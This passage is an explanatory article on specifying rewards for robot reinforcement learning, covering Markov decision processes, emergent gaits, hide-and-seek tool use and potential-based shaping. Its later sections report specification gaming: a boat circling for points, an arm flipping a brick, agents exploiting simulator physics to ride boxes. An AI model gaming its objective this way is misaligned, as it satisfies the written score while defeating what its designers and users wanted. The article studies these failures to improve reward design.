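# Specifying robot objectives so that reinforcement learning produces behaviour its designers would endorse

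## What does it mean for a robot's behaviour to emerge from its objective?

Reinforcement learning produces a robot's behaviour by trial and error. Engineers write a rule that scores what the robot does, let the robot act many thousands of times, usually in a simulator, and run an algorithm that makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. They do not write the movements themselves, so a legged robot that learns to walk this way can end up with a gait that none of them pictured beforehand. Such a gait is emergent behaviour, which nobody wrote down and which results from optimising a score in a particular environment.

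Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attributes part of reinforcement learning's appeal to the fact that designers can write a score without knowing how to solve the task. They only need to be able to tell a better solution from a worse one, so the robot may find solutions they could never have supplied. The same freedom causes problems because designers write the score with certain situations in mind, but the robot encounters others during training, where the score may favour behaviour the designers would have ruled out.

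### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. At each time step $t$ the robot is in a state $s_t$, which might include its position, speed and surroundings, and takes an action $a_t$, such as turning its wheels. The world then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. These transition probabilities make up the dynamics model, which describes how the world and the people in it respond to what the robot does. In robotics this model is usually a simulator. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything that affects what comes next, such as whether the floor is wet if wet floors are slippery.

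A reward function $R(s, a)$ gives the robot a number for each situation and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule that the robot learns, and gives the probability of each action in each state. One run of a policy leaves behind a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish, and the total reward along that trajectory is the return. The learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

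$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots\,\big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward $R(s_t, a_t)$ that the robot receives at step $t$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ averages over the trajectories that the policy produces, because chance can make the same policy's total reward vary between runs. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to 1, makes later rewards count for less. It keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end and determines how far into the future rewards affect the robot's behaviour. Roy gives the rule of thumb that rewards matter for about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so $\gamma = 0.99$ means a horizon of roughly 100 steps, or ten seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second.

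The designer's share in all this is easiest to see from $p_\pi(\tau)$, the probability that the policy $\pi$ produces one particular trajectory $\tau$:

$$p_\pi(\tau) = P_0(s_0)\prod_{t} P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $P_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The dynamics determine which trajectories a policy can bring about, and the reward function determines which of them count as good. The designer writes both, or borrows them. The algorithm supplies only $\pi$, and a change to either of the other two can change which $\pi$ is best.

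The algorithm can learn without being given the transition probabilities. In Q-learning, a widely used method, the robot estimates the return it can expect from each action in each state. After every step, it moves the old estimate towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action now available. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one in case it turns out to be better. Motor torques vary continuously and cannot all be listed in a table, so for them engineers more often adjust the policy's own parameters in the direction that raises the expected return. With either method, the dynamics affect what the robot learns through its experience, so if the simulator makes an event rare or harmless, the robot learns to treat it that way.

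### A robot and a wet floor

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a building. It earns 10 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step. One route crosses a wet floor and takes 4 steps, and a dry detour takes 8. With probability $p$, the robot slips once on the wet route, loses 20, and then continues to the goal. For now, we ignore discounting ($\gamma = 1$).

The dry route always returns 10 − 8 = 2. A wet crossing returns 10 − 4 = 6 if the robot keeps its footing and −14 if it slips, which happens with probability *p*, so the expected return is 6 − 20*p*. The two routes have equal expected returns when 6 − 20*p* = 2, or *p* = 0.2. The best policy is to cross the water when *p* is below 0.2 and to go round when it is above, although the designer wrote no instruction about either route.

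Suppose the simulator underestimates how slippery the wet floor is, using a slip probability of *p* = 0.05 when the real value is *p* = 0.3. In training, a wet crossing averages 5 and the detour 2, so the robot learns to cross. On the real floor, a wet crossing averages 0, while the detour would still bring 2. The reward function was exactly what the designer meant. The robot still crosses, and slips three times in ten, because of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a simulator and the physical world respond to the same actions.

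Suppose instead that the simulator has the correct value, *p* = 0.3, but the designer forgot the slip penalty. The wet route would then score 6 even if the robot fell every time, so the robot would take it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) notes in its list of common errors that the reward does not depend on any desired outcome that the reward function leaves out.

On the real floor, both mistakes produce the same behaviour, in which the robot takes the wet route and slips three times in ten. An engineer could not tell from watching it which mistake to fix, and fixing the wrong one can cause bad behaviour elsewhere. Suppose the engineer leaves the simulator at *p* = 0.05 and raises the slip penalty to 100. The wet crossing is then worth 6 − 5 = 1 in simulation, so the robot learns to take the detour. If the engineer uses the same penalty in training for another building,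 where the simulator is accurate and *p* is 0.1, the robot will take the detour there too, even though under the original penalty the wet crossing was worth 4 and the detour only 2.

Even the correct penalty implies a trade-off that may not be obvious to the designer. The break-even probability is the 4 steps saved divided by the penalty for a slip, so a penalty of 20 means accepting up to one slip in five crossings to save four steps. Many people who would readily choose 20 would object to that trade-off. The discount factor looks like a technical detail, but it can also make the robot accept a higher risk of falling. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and any slip falling on the second step, the break-even probability rises from 0.2 to about 0.26, because the goal at the end of the longer route now counts for less.

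### Surprise and endorsement

Designers endorse a behaviour if, having seen it and its effects, they would accept it as what they wanted. This is separate from whether the behaviour surprises them. Anyone who reads the reward function closely could predict how the robot without a slip penalty will behave, but nobody wants that behaviour. The behaviour of the robot that takes the dry route at *p* = 0.3 is equally predictable, and it is welcome.

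Surprising behaviour can be welcome too. In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017), Anca Dragan, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes an autonomous car at an intersection that received a higher reward if the human driver went through first. Cars that treat people as moving obstacles tend to get stuck at four-way stops. Dragan and her collaborators instead modelled the other driver as taking the car's plan as fixed and making the best response to it. The car searched for the plan that would earn the most reward given that response. It began to back up, which nobody had scripted, making it safer for the other driver to go and signalling them to do so. In a driving-simulator study, cars that planned with this model earned significantly more reward from people's reactions than cars that used the obstacle model. The car replanned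 at every step instead of learning a policy by trial and error, so this is not strictly reinforcement learning, but the behaviour depends in the same way on a reward and a model of the world's response.

The more familiar surprises are behaviours the designer would not endorse. In experiments from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), some simulated humanoids that were supposed to walk or crawl flailed wildly and still collected at least three quarters of the benchmark's score. Scoring highly on the written reward while doing badly at what the designer wanted is called reward hacking.

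The definition of endorsement mentions effects because the robot's own movements may not show what is wrong. *Mitigating undesirable emergent behavior arising between driver and semi-automated vehicle* (Melman, Beckers and Abbink, 2020) discusses a lane-keeping system that guides the driver through forces on the steering wheel. At a fixed speed, the system made driving safer and more comfortable, but drivers who had its support started speeding, and the benefit disappeared. Neither inspecting the car alone nor studying drivers without it would have revealed this. When the researchers weakened the assistance above the speed limit, drivers settled at around the limit.

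Melman and his colleagues contributed their paper to *Emergent Behaviors in Human-Robot Systems*, a workshop that the conference Robotics: Science and Systems (RSS) held online on 12 July 2020. Its organisers observed that some surprising robot behaviours are merely side effects of misspecified objectives, while many others contribute significantly to the task. In the RSS flyer, they asked how such behaviours form, how to predict them, which kinds people would like to see in real applications, and how to reduce their risks. They mainly had in mind habits that develop over repeated interaction between several agents, some of them human, but their questions apply just as well to a robot working alone.

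Dragan, one of the speakers, distinguishes between how to optimise and what to optimise. Most research in control and reinforcement learning addresses the first question by looking for the behaviour that maximises a given reward. Dragan asks the second. In *Learning Intended Costs*, a talk abstract from February of the same year, she contrasted the cost that someone specifies with the cost that they intend (a cost is a reward with its sign reversed) and called optimising the intended cost a much harder job. Dragan (2023) recalls in *Optimized Misalignment* that early in her career, robots failed at instructions as plain as picking a thing up without hitting anything, and researchers could treat the reward function as something that "falls from the sky". She began to worry about the objective as optimisation improved, which makes sense because a robot too clumsy to find the wet route never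 exposes the missing slip penalty. By July 2025, when she spoke at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) as a researcher at Google DeepMind, she described the choice of objective in *What to optimize for* as "the deeper and harder question".

### The reward design problem

A mathematical form of the question already existed. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated two quantities that reinforcement learning usually runs together: the reward that an agent learns from, and the fitness by which someone outside the agent judges how it did. They defined the optimal reward function as

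$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{h \mid A, r, E}\big[F(h)\big]$$

and the search for it is the reward design problem. The formula reads most easily from the inside out. Take a candidate reward $r$ from the set $\mathcal{R}$ of those under consideration. Draw an environment $E$ from the range of environments in which the agent ought to do well. Let the agent $A$ learn there with $r$ as its reward, record the history $h$ of everything that happens, and grade that history with the fitness function $F$. Repeat this over many environments and average the grades. The best reward is the one with the highest average.

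Singh and colleagues were thinking of animals, so their $F$ is something like reproductive success, and evolution does the searching. For a robot, $F$ is the designer's evaluation of the trained robot, and the designer does the searching. In the wet building, suppose $F$ is the original scoring, with its penalty of 20 for a slip. Half the floors have *p* = 0.05 and half have *p* = 0.3, and the robot learns on each. If its reward includes the penalty of 20, the robot crosses the first kind of floor and goes around the second, for an average fitness of 3.5. With no penalty it crosses both and averages 2.5. With a penalty of 100 it avoids both and averages 2. Any penalty between about 13.3 and 80 does as well as 20, so the best reward need not be a copy of $F$. On the safer floors alone, the rewards with a penalty of 20 and with no penalty would produce the same fitness.

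Sometimes copying the fitness function $F$ as the reward is a poor choice. Singh and colleagues showed this with a simulated creature in a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for each time step on which the creature was not hungry. Drinking did not add to fitness, but a thirsty creature could not eat, and thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step after a drink. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, each assigning a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The best one made being hungry and thirsty slightly worse (−0.05) than being hungry alone (−0.01). Every reward function that beat the best purely hunger-based one penalised thirst in this way, and only a narrow range of penalties worked. When the reward made quenched thirst too attractive, the creature kept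 its thirst quenched but ate too little.

A perfect learner with unlimited time would presumably have discovered from the food reward alone that water is useful. The thirst penalty helps because this learner is limited, so the optimal reward depends on the agent as well as the task. A reward that worked with one robot learning algorithm may therefore not be the best one for another, even if the designer's wishes have not changed.

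Two features of the experiment rarely apply in robotics. The creature learned in the same world in which it was graded, whereas a robot commonly learns in a simulator and is evaluated in the real world. $F$ was also a count that a computer could keep, so the researchers could grade thousands of candidates automatically. A robot designer's $F$ is the intended objective, meaning what the designer wants, and it may never have been written down. The designer instead writes a proxy reward, which is an imperfect substitute for the intended objective, and the robot optimises that.

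## When has a simple objective produced behaviour its designers welcomed?

Some short proxy rewards have worked well without describing the behaviour that resulted. Examples come from three projects, which trained a four-legged robot, simulated bodies on obstacle courses, and simulated hide-and-seek players. All three also produced behaviour the researchers did not want, sometimes after a single change to the reward or the training world.

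### Gaits from the cost of energy

Horses walk at low speeds, trot at moderate speeds and gallop at high speeds. Engineers have often programmed such gaits into four-legged robots by fixing the order in which the feet touch the ground. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, prescribed no order. At each time step, their robot received the reward

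$$r = -20\,|v_x - v^{*}| - v_y^2 - \omega^2 \;-\; 0.04\,\boldsymbol{\tau}^{\top}\dot{\boldsymbol{q}} \;+\; 20\,v^{*}$$

The first three terms penalise the robot for missing its target speed $v^{*}$, drifting sideways and turning ($v_x$ is its forward speed, $v_y$ its sideways speed and $\omega$ its rate of turn). The fourth penalises energy use. It multiplies the torque $\tau$ at each of the 12 motors by the speed $\dot{q}$ of that joint to get mechanical power, then adds up the results. The last term is a bonus for staying up, which the robot receives at every step until the run ends. The run ends early if the robot's body sinks too low or tilts too far.

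Standing still scores zero, because the penalty for missing the target speed cancels the bonus. If the robot moves straight ahead at a speed $v$ no higher than the target, the reward simplifies to $20v - 0.04P$, where $P$ is the total power. Power is energy per metre, $E$, multiplied by speed, so the reward equals $v\,(20 - 0.04E)$. At any given speed, the gait that uses the least energy per metre therefore scores highest.

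The gait that uses the least energy depends on the speed. Fu and colleagues made a conventional controller walk, trot and bounce at various speeds in simulation, and plotted the energy each gait used per metre. The curves crossed, much as they do for horses. Walking used the least energy at low speeds, trotting at around 0.9 metres per second, and bouncing, a relative of the gallop, at high speeds. A robot that has to reach a set speed and is penalised for the energy it uses should therefore change gait as the target speed rises.

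The researchers trained a separate policy for each of three target speeds on slightly uneven simulated ground, using the same reward weights for all three. They then ran the policies on a physical Unitree A1 robot, which weighs about 12 kg.

| Target speed (m/s) | Gait that emerged | Energy per metre, learned policy | Energy per metre, conventional controller | Speed of the physical robot (m/s) |
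|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | walk | 30.7 | 87.0 | 0.396 |
| 0.9 | trot | 41.2 | 77.2 | 0.914 |
| 1.5 | bounce | 90.7 | 93.9 | 1.714 |

The energy figures come from simulation, because the researchers could not directly measure the real motors' energy use. The conventional controller was not designed to save energy when swinging the legs, so it is a fairly weak baseline, and at the highest speed the learned policy used only 3% less energy. If the figures are in joules, the energy penalty removed about 6% of the walking robot's maximum possible reward and 18% of the bouncing robot's. Even a small reward term can determine the gait when the other terms allow several gaits.

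The gaits transferred to the physical robot without further training. A module trained in simulation estimated conditions such as friction and load from the robot's recent movements. Sensors in the feet recorded the same order of footfalls as in simulation, and the walk and trot stayed close to their target speeds, though the bounce was 14% too fast. The robot could still walk and trot while carrying a kilogram of bottled water, twice the heaviest load in training. The researchers didn't test the bounce with this load because the extra weight would have kept the operator from lifting the robot quickly if something went wrong.

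Saving energy may not fully explain why gaits change, and *DeepTransition* (2023) proposes that avoiding falls matters more. When its four-legged robots switched from a walk to a trot on flat ground, they saved energy and became less likely to fall. When they crossed a series of gaps, they switched from trotting to leaping off all four feet at once. Of the criteria compared, only the avoidance of falls improved on both kinds of ground. In the A1 experiments, however, the bonus for staying up did not produce a usable gait without the energy penalty.

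### Obstacles that make jumping worthwhile

Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, kept the reward simple and made the training world more complicated. Working at DeepMind, they trained three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker that could not move sideways, a quadruped and a humanoid. The quadruped's reward was

$$r = v_x + 0.05\,n_z - 0.01\,\lVert u\rVert^2$$

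where $v_x$ is again forward speed, $n_z$ runs from 1 when the body is upright to −1 when it is upside down, and $u$ is the set of motor torques. The humanoid also earned most of its reward from forward speed, usually up to a cap of 4 metres per second. It received a small bonus for each step without a fall, and small penalties for effort and for straying from the middle of the track.

On flat ground, this reward gives a body little reason to jump, since jumping takes effort and walking already moves it forward. If there is a gap in the track, the body has to clear it to earn much more reward. The researchers generated a new course for every run, with hurdles, gaps, walls to weave between, platforms to duck under or jump onto, and rough ground. The policy received the height of the terrain ahead as an input. The walker learned to crouch and to jump hurdles nearly as tall as itself. The quadruped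 learned to climb some obstacles and go around others, although its reward had no term for turning.

Varied terrain also made jumping easier to discover. A walker can learn to clear hurdles only if it sometimes gets over one by chance, which almost never happens when all of them are tall. The walker improved faster when the hurdles grew taller along the course than when high and low ones came in random order. The researchers also tested policies on slippery surfaces, rubble and slopes, and with weakened motors, none of which the policies had met in training. Policies trained on hurdles did markedly better than those trained on flat ground in some of these tests.

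The results for the humanoid, which had 21 motorised joints, were less satisfactory. Heess and colleagues describe some of them as "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits". Training runs that differed only in their random starting values produced quite different movements. Some of the variation came with slower learning or lower final scores, which suggests that training had got stuck on a poor solution. The rest did not affect the score, because the reward formula covers speed, effort and position on the track, and a humanoid can satisfy it with many different movements of its arms and trunk. The researchers did get several good-looking runners for each type of terrain, but they had to identify them by eye.

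### Tool use and exploits in hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) used a reward that did not specify how the agents should move. Two teams of simulated agents, roughly spherical and simpler than robots, played hide-and-seek in an arena with boxes, ramps and walls. They could move, grab objects and lock them in place. At each step, the hiders received 1 if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. During the first 96 of the 240 steps, the seekers could not move and neither team scored. Any agent that went too far outside the arena lost 10 points.

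At first, the agents just ran and chased. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters from boxes and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before building. The researchers expected the progression to end there. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box and ride it across the arena to the shelter. Eventually the hiders learned to lock all the boxes first. The reward stayed the same throughout, but each new strategy changed what the other team had to do to score.

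Baker and colleagues tracked these stages by counting how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. They also tested whether the skills carried over to five other tasks after further training. Agents from hide-and-seek did slightly better on three of them than agents that started from scratch or that had learned by exploring for novelty. On another task, building a shelter around a cylinder, the agents that started from scratch learned slightly faster, even though the hide-and-seek agents had spent millions of games building shelters.

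Riding a box works because of a flaw in the simulated physics. An agent's movement command applies a force to its body even when it isn't touching the ground, so an agent that stands on a box and holds it can carry the box along. A physical robot could not travel this way. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reported other exploits from OpenAI's account of the project. Hiders used errors in the contact physics to push ramps out of the arena, and seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves into the air. Before the researchers patched the original objective by adding the penalty of 10 for leaving the arena, hiders would occasionally take a box and run away with it forever.

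The researchers had mixed views of box riding. Their paper counts it among the six stages of emergent strategy, but also gives it as an example of unwanted behaviour that better-designed environments should prevent. In Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, Bowen Baker said the team had not expected it, "but it was exciting when it did" happen. The result was welcome in a study of how competition produces new strategies, but an engineer training a warehouse robot in the same simulator would have to discard the policy.

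### When simple objectives work

The main evidence for a penalty grounded in physics comes from four-legged robots. When Fu and colleagues removed the energy penalty, every policy tapped its feet at high frequency, which wastes energy and could burn out real motors. *LoComposition* (2026) reports a similar effect. Without an energy penalty or any terms describing a gait, its robot crossed rough terrain in a bounding gait that used a lot of energy. Adding the penalty made the robot trot instead and use 76% less energy to carry its weight a given distance.

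Saving energy worked so well here because it coincided with other things the designers wanted. As the A1's energy use fell during training, so did its foot slip, its torques and the abruptness of its actions, which other researchers penalise separately. Penalising effort does not always produce good movement, since the simulated humanoid was also penalised for its torques and some of its gaits still looked odd. The hide-and-seek agents had no penalty for effort, so some welcome behaviour can emerge without one.

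Results from all three projects support varying the training conditions. On perfectly flat ground, all ten of the A1's training runs ended in tilted, unstable gaits, even though the reward penalised energy use. In hide-and-seek, the number of strategy stages fell from six to two when the researchers removed the walls and fixed the number of players, the boxes and the starting positions. A policy that works only because of a peculiarity of one setting will score badly once the setting varies.

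Varying the training conditions only eliminates behaviour that fails in some of them. The arenas had different walls and boxes, but agents could push themselves along without touching the ground in all of them, so riding a box always worked. Likewise, variety won't correct a humanoid's ugly run if it still gets the humanoid over the hurdles. More variety can also make learning harder. When Fu and colleagues trained a single policy on randomly chosen target speeds, it learned only to walk and trot, and trotted inefficiently at high speeds. They had to train specialist policies for the three speeds first, then have the general policy copy them early in its training.

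In all three projects, people could also recognise good behaviour. This did not help the robots learn, but it let the researchers sort the results in ways they could not by score alone. A trot is easy to identify from a record of footfalls, and a shelter is easy to see. Judging gets harder when the robot meets the objective by unexpected means. In a variant of hide-and-seek, hiders had to protect food from seekers, and Baker and colleagues expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner before they could move and walled them in with boxes. The researchers could not use the score to decide whether to accept that as protecting food.

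The short formulas also leave out some of what the designers specified. The A1's runs ended if its body dropped below 28 cm or tilted too far, and the policy could only command joint angles within about 9 or 23 degrees of a standing pose, depending on the joint. Such rules exclude many strange ways of moving, so the reward does not need to penalise them.

### Few terms or many in current robots

Rewards for humanoids have often had more than 20 terms, according to Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*. They used fewer than ten to train walking policies for the Unitree G1 and Booster T1, and the policies also worked on the physical robots. The main terms rewarded following a commanded speed and direction. Others concerned style and stability, such as how high to lift the feet, keeping them parallel, staying near a default pose and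 avoiding jerky actions. Even this shorter reward describes walking in much more detail than the A1's did. In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) used two terms for the task and a penalty for falling, but still needed several more to keep the trunk upright, the upper body near its usual pose and the actions smooth. They tested their humanoids only in simulation.

Rewards with many hand-added terms are still in use. *HORIZON* (2026) lists 14 weighted terms for a legged robot, and *CLOT* (2026), on humanoids that follow a human operator's movements, has 12 positive terms as well as penalties. *FORGE* (2026) uses separate groups of terms for when a humanoid's feet should touch the ground and for its posture and hand movements. In *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward for jumping includes a penalty to prevent "spurious small hops", which could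 otherwise earn reward without a proper jump. These examples do not show how common long rewards are compared with simple ones.

Designers who have recently used short rewards have often specified the style of movement outside the reward. *OmniRetarget* (2025) needs only five reward terms because its humanoid has clean reference motions to copy. *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026) trains a robot in 11 gaits with one reward and no style terms, because a built-in rhythm generator sets the order of the footfalls. Designers sometimes still specify the gait even when the objective is to save energy. In *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), one part of the system selects an economical gait, but the reward for the part that moves the legs still includes terms that enforce that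 gait.

Designers also still have to choose the weights. *ECO* (2026) notes that they usually keep energy penalties too weak to reduce torque much, because they fear disrupting the main task, and that the penalty weights have no clear physical meaning. It makes energy a constraint instead of another penalty. In *LoComposition*, the energy weight determines how much of its ability to cross rough terrain the robot gives up for efficiency. The study of 11 gaits used the same weights throughout, and its ranking of the gaits depends on those weights.

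## Why does a reward that looks right produce behaviour nobody wanted?

A reward usually looks right because a higher score goes with a better result in the behaviour its designer has in mind. When the robot behaves in ways the designer didn't consider, the score can rise for other reasons. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, counted around 60 examples of artificial agents that satisfied an objective as written without achieving its purpose.

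These cases come from different mistakes, which need different fixes. A designer can reward a proxy for the goal, measure a quantity in the wrong place, leave out something that matters, or add guiding rewards that the robot can collect forever. Krakovna and colleagues also list cases where an agent exploits simulator errors, learns from a faulty reward derived from human feedback, or tampers with the reward signal.

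### A score that stands in for the goal

In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the company's researchers assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark.

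The trained boat found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than it could have earned by completing the course normally.

The score is probably a fair measure of racing for people trying to win, because a boat has to travel along the route to reach new targets, but the researchers' assumption failed for a player that was not racing.

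### A quantity measured at the wrong place

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. When they rewarded only the finished stack, the arm made no progress, because random movements almost never produce one. So they also rewarded partial success. In the final version, the reward was 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 cm above the table and 1 for stacking it.

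During the design of these terms, the arm learned to flip the brick over instead of picking it up. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the grasping reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which ends up on top when the brick is upside down. The height of that face is a good measure of lifting as long as the brick stays upright. They suggest also requiring the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick, but they note that a designer can easily miss one of these conditions.

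Another failure in the same project had a different cause. The arm held on to the brick because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Under the final values, holding the brick earned 0.25 per time step and keeping the bricks stacked earned 1. If placing the brick takes four steps with no reward, the arm gives up 4 × 0.25 = 1 point. It then earns 0.75 more per step than it would by holding on, so it recovers the lost point within two steps, and the best policy is to stack. But an arm that has never completed a stack has experienced only the loss, so it can get stuck holding the brick even though the reward ranks the two outcomes correctly.

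### A concern the reward leaves out

A robot will give up any amount of what its reward leaves out for a small gain in what the reward includes. The delivery robot with no slip penalty, for example, will accept any amount of slipping for a small increase in reward.

Suppose a cleaning robot puts a share $x$ of its effort into speed and the rest into care. Its owner values the result at $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{1-x}$, so more of either is better, but each extra bit adds less value. An even split is best for the owner, with a value of 1.41. If the reward counts only speed, $\sqrt{x}$, the robot puts all its effort into speed, and the value falls to 1. Moving the last tenth of its effort from care to speed adds 0.05 to the value of speed and removes 0.32 from the value of care. If the owner's value used logarithms instead of square roots, the loss would have no limit.

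Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) give a general result, cited in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). When a proxy depends on only some of the features that matter, optimising it can drive the true value arbitrarily low, provided that each feature brings diminishing returns and becomes harder to increase as it grows.

Some omissions from a reward do no harm. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If the reward includes only the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one, although it sometimes gives unequal sets the same value. If the reward includes only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two. Roughly speaking,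 an omission is safe when the missing items together matter no more than any single item the reward includes, but a designer can apply this rule only by knowing what is missing.

### Guidance that the robot can collect for ever

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a learner to balance on a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They used reward shaping, which means adding rewards to guide learning towards a goal. In the well-known account of an early attempt, they rewarded the learner for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles.

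Numbers show how strong the pull can be. Put a robot in a corridor five steps from a goal worth 10. Add 1 point for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step away, with a discount factor of 0.99. A robot that steps forward and back for ever earns a point on every other step:

$$1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 50.3$$

Walking straight to the goal earns 4.9 in guidance and 9.6 for the discounted prize, or 14.5 in total. Even if the robot were already next to the goal, it would turn back and start the loop, because that would earn 49.7, while the last step would earn 1 + 10 = 11.

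A bigger prize would help only if it exceeded about 49. That fix is also fragile, because raising the discount factor to 0.999, so that the robot plans further ahead, makes the loop worth about 500.

Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, uses a similar reward to illustrate a misaligned objective. The robot is rewarded for making as many moves towards the goal as possible, which gives it a reason never to arrive. Knox contrasts this with a reward of −1 per step until the goal, which adds up to the negative of the time taken. Giving 0 for a step towards the goal and −1 for any other step also removes the incentive to loop, but it makes the reward depend on the designer's opinion of each move. The reward will be wrong if somebody moves the goal or if the designer has misjudged which moves lead there.

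### Potential-based shaping

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a form of guidance that cannot create such a loop. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the robot moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discounted total of this extra reward over a run of $T$ steps is

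$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The sum telescopes because every state between the first and the last contributes two terms that cancel. Arriving at $s_1$ adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and leaving it one step later subtracts the same amount. Only the terms for the first and last states remain. The last state's term, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, shrinks to zero if the run goes on for ever and the potentials are bounded, and it is zero if the run ends in a state with zero potential. In both cases, every policy gains the same total, $-\Phi(s_0)$, from a given start, so the guidance cannot change which policy is best.

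If the potential in the corridor is minus the distance to the goal, it starts at −5. The first step forward earns 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04 in guidance, and the step back earns 0.99 × (−5) + 4 = −0.95. Repeating these two steps forever earns a discounted total of exactly 5. Walking straight to the goal or standing still earns the same total. The loop therefore earns no more guidance than any other behaviour, and a robot that reaches the goal also earns 9.6 for doing so.

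Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any guidance without this form changes the best policy in at least one task. A designer who knows their task well may still use such guidance safely, but cannot rely on the theorem to justify it.

Under the theorem, adding potential-based guidance preserves the best policy under the original reward, even if that policy is bad. This matters for the CoastRunners boat because Krakovna and colleagues attribute its circling to badly designed shaping, whereas OpenAI treats the score as a poor proxy. If the designers had rewarded finishing and added the targets as guidance, they could have rewritten the guidance as a potential and made finishing the best policy again. But the game gave no reward for progress, so the targets were the whole objective. Adding potential-based guidance to that score would leave circling in the lagoon as attractive as before. Designers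 can distinguish the two mistakes by asking what the best behaviour would be without the guidance.

The way a run ends can also break the guarantee. Suppose the corridor's designer adds 5 to every potential, so that it is 0 at the start and 5 at the goal, and the run also ends if the robot falls. A robot that takes four steps and falls just short of the goal collects 0.99⁴ × 4 = 3.84 in guidance, while one that stands still collects nothing. If the original reward gave both of them zero, the guidance makes falling score higher than standing still. Setting the potential to zero in every state where a run ends removes this advantage.

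Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the classical guarantee for reward shaping covers a fixed potential, whereas many current systems revise their shaping as they learn. Researchers have extended the theory to some changing potentials, but Knox warns that users often overlook the original result's assumptions, including that the learner can store a separate value for every state.

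The theorem also does not guarantee how quickly a robot will learn. If a wall stands between the robot and the goal, a potential based on straight-line distance leads the robot into the wall. Going around the wall remains the best policy, but a robot with limited training may never find it. The theorem does not apply to terms such as an energy penalty, which designers add to change the best policy.

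Researchers in autonomous driving have often added guidance without such protection. Knox reports that 13 of 19 papers on the subject used reward shaping. Of the eight that he and his co-authors examined in full, none used a recognised safe method, two acknowledged that they were shaping the reward, and one mentioned that this could do harm. Knox recommends first writing a reward for the outcome and keeping any guidance separate.

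Designers can sometimes avoid using guidance terms in the reward. Popov and colleagues also started some training runs partway through the stacking task, in positions that an already trained controller had reached. The arm then learned to stack when rewarded only for the finished stack, with less than an hour's worth of experience on 16 simulated robots. This method leaves no guidance terms for the arm to exploit, but it requires a person or a controller that can already do the task.

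### When is a proxy certain to be safe?

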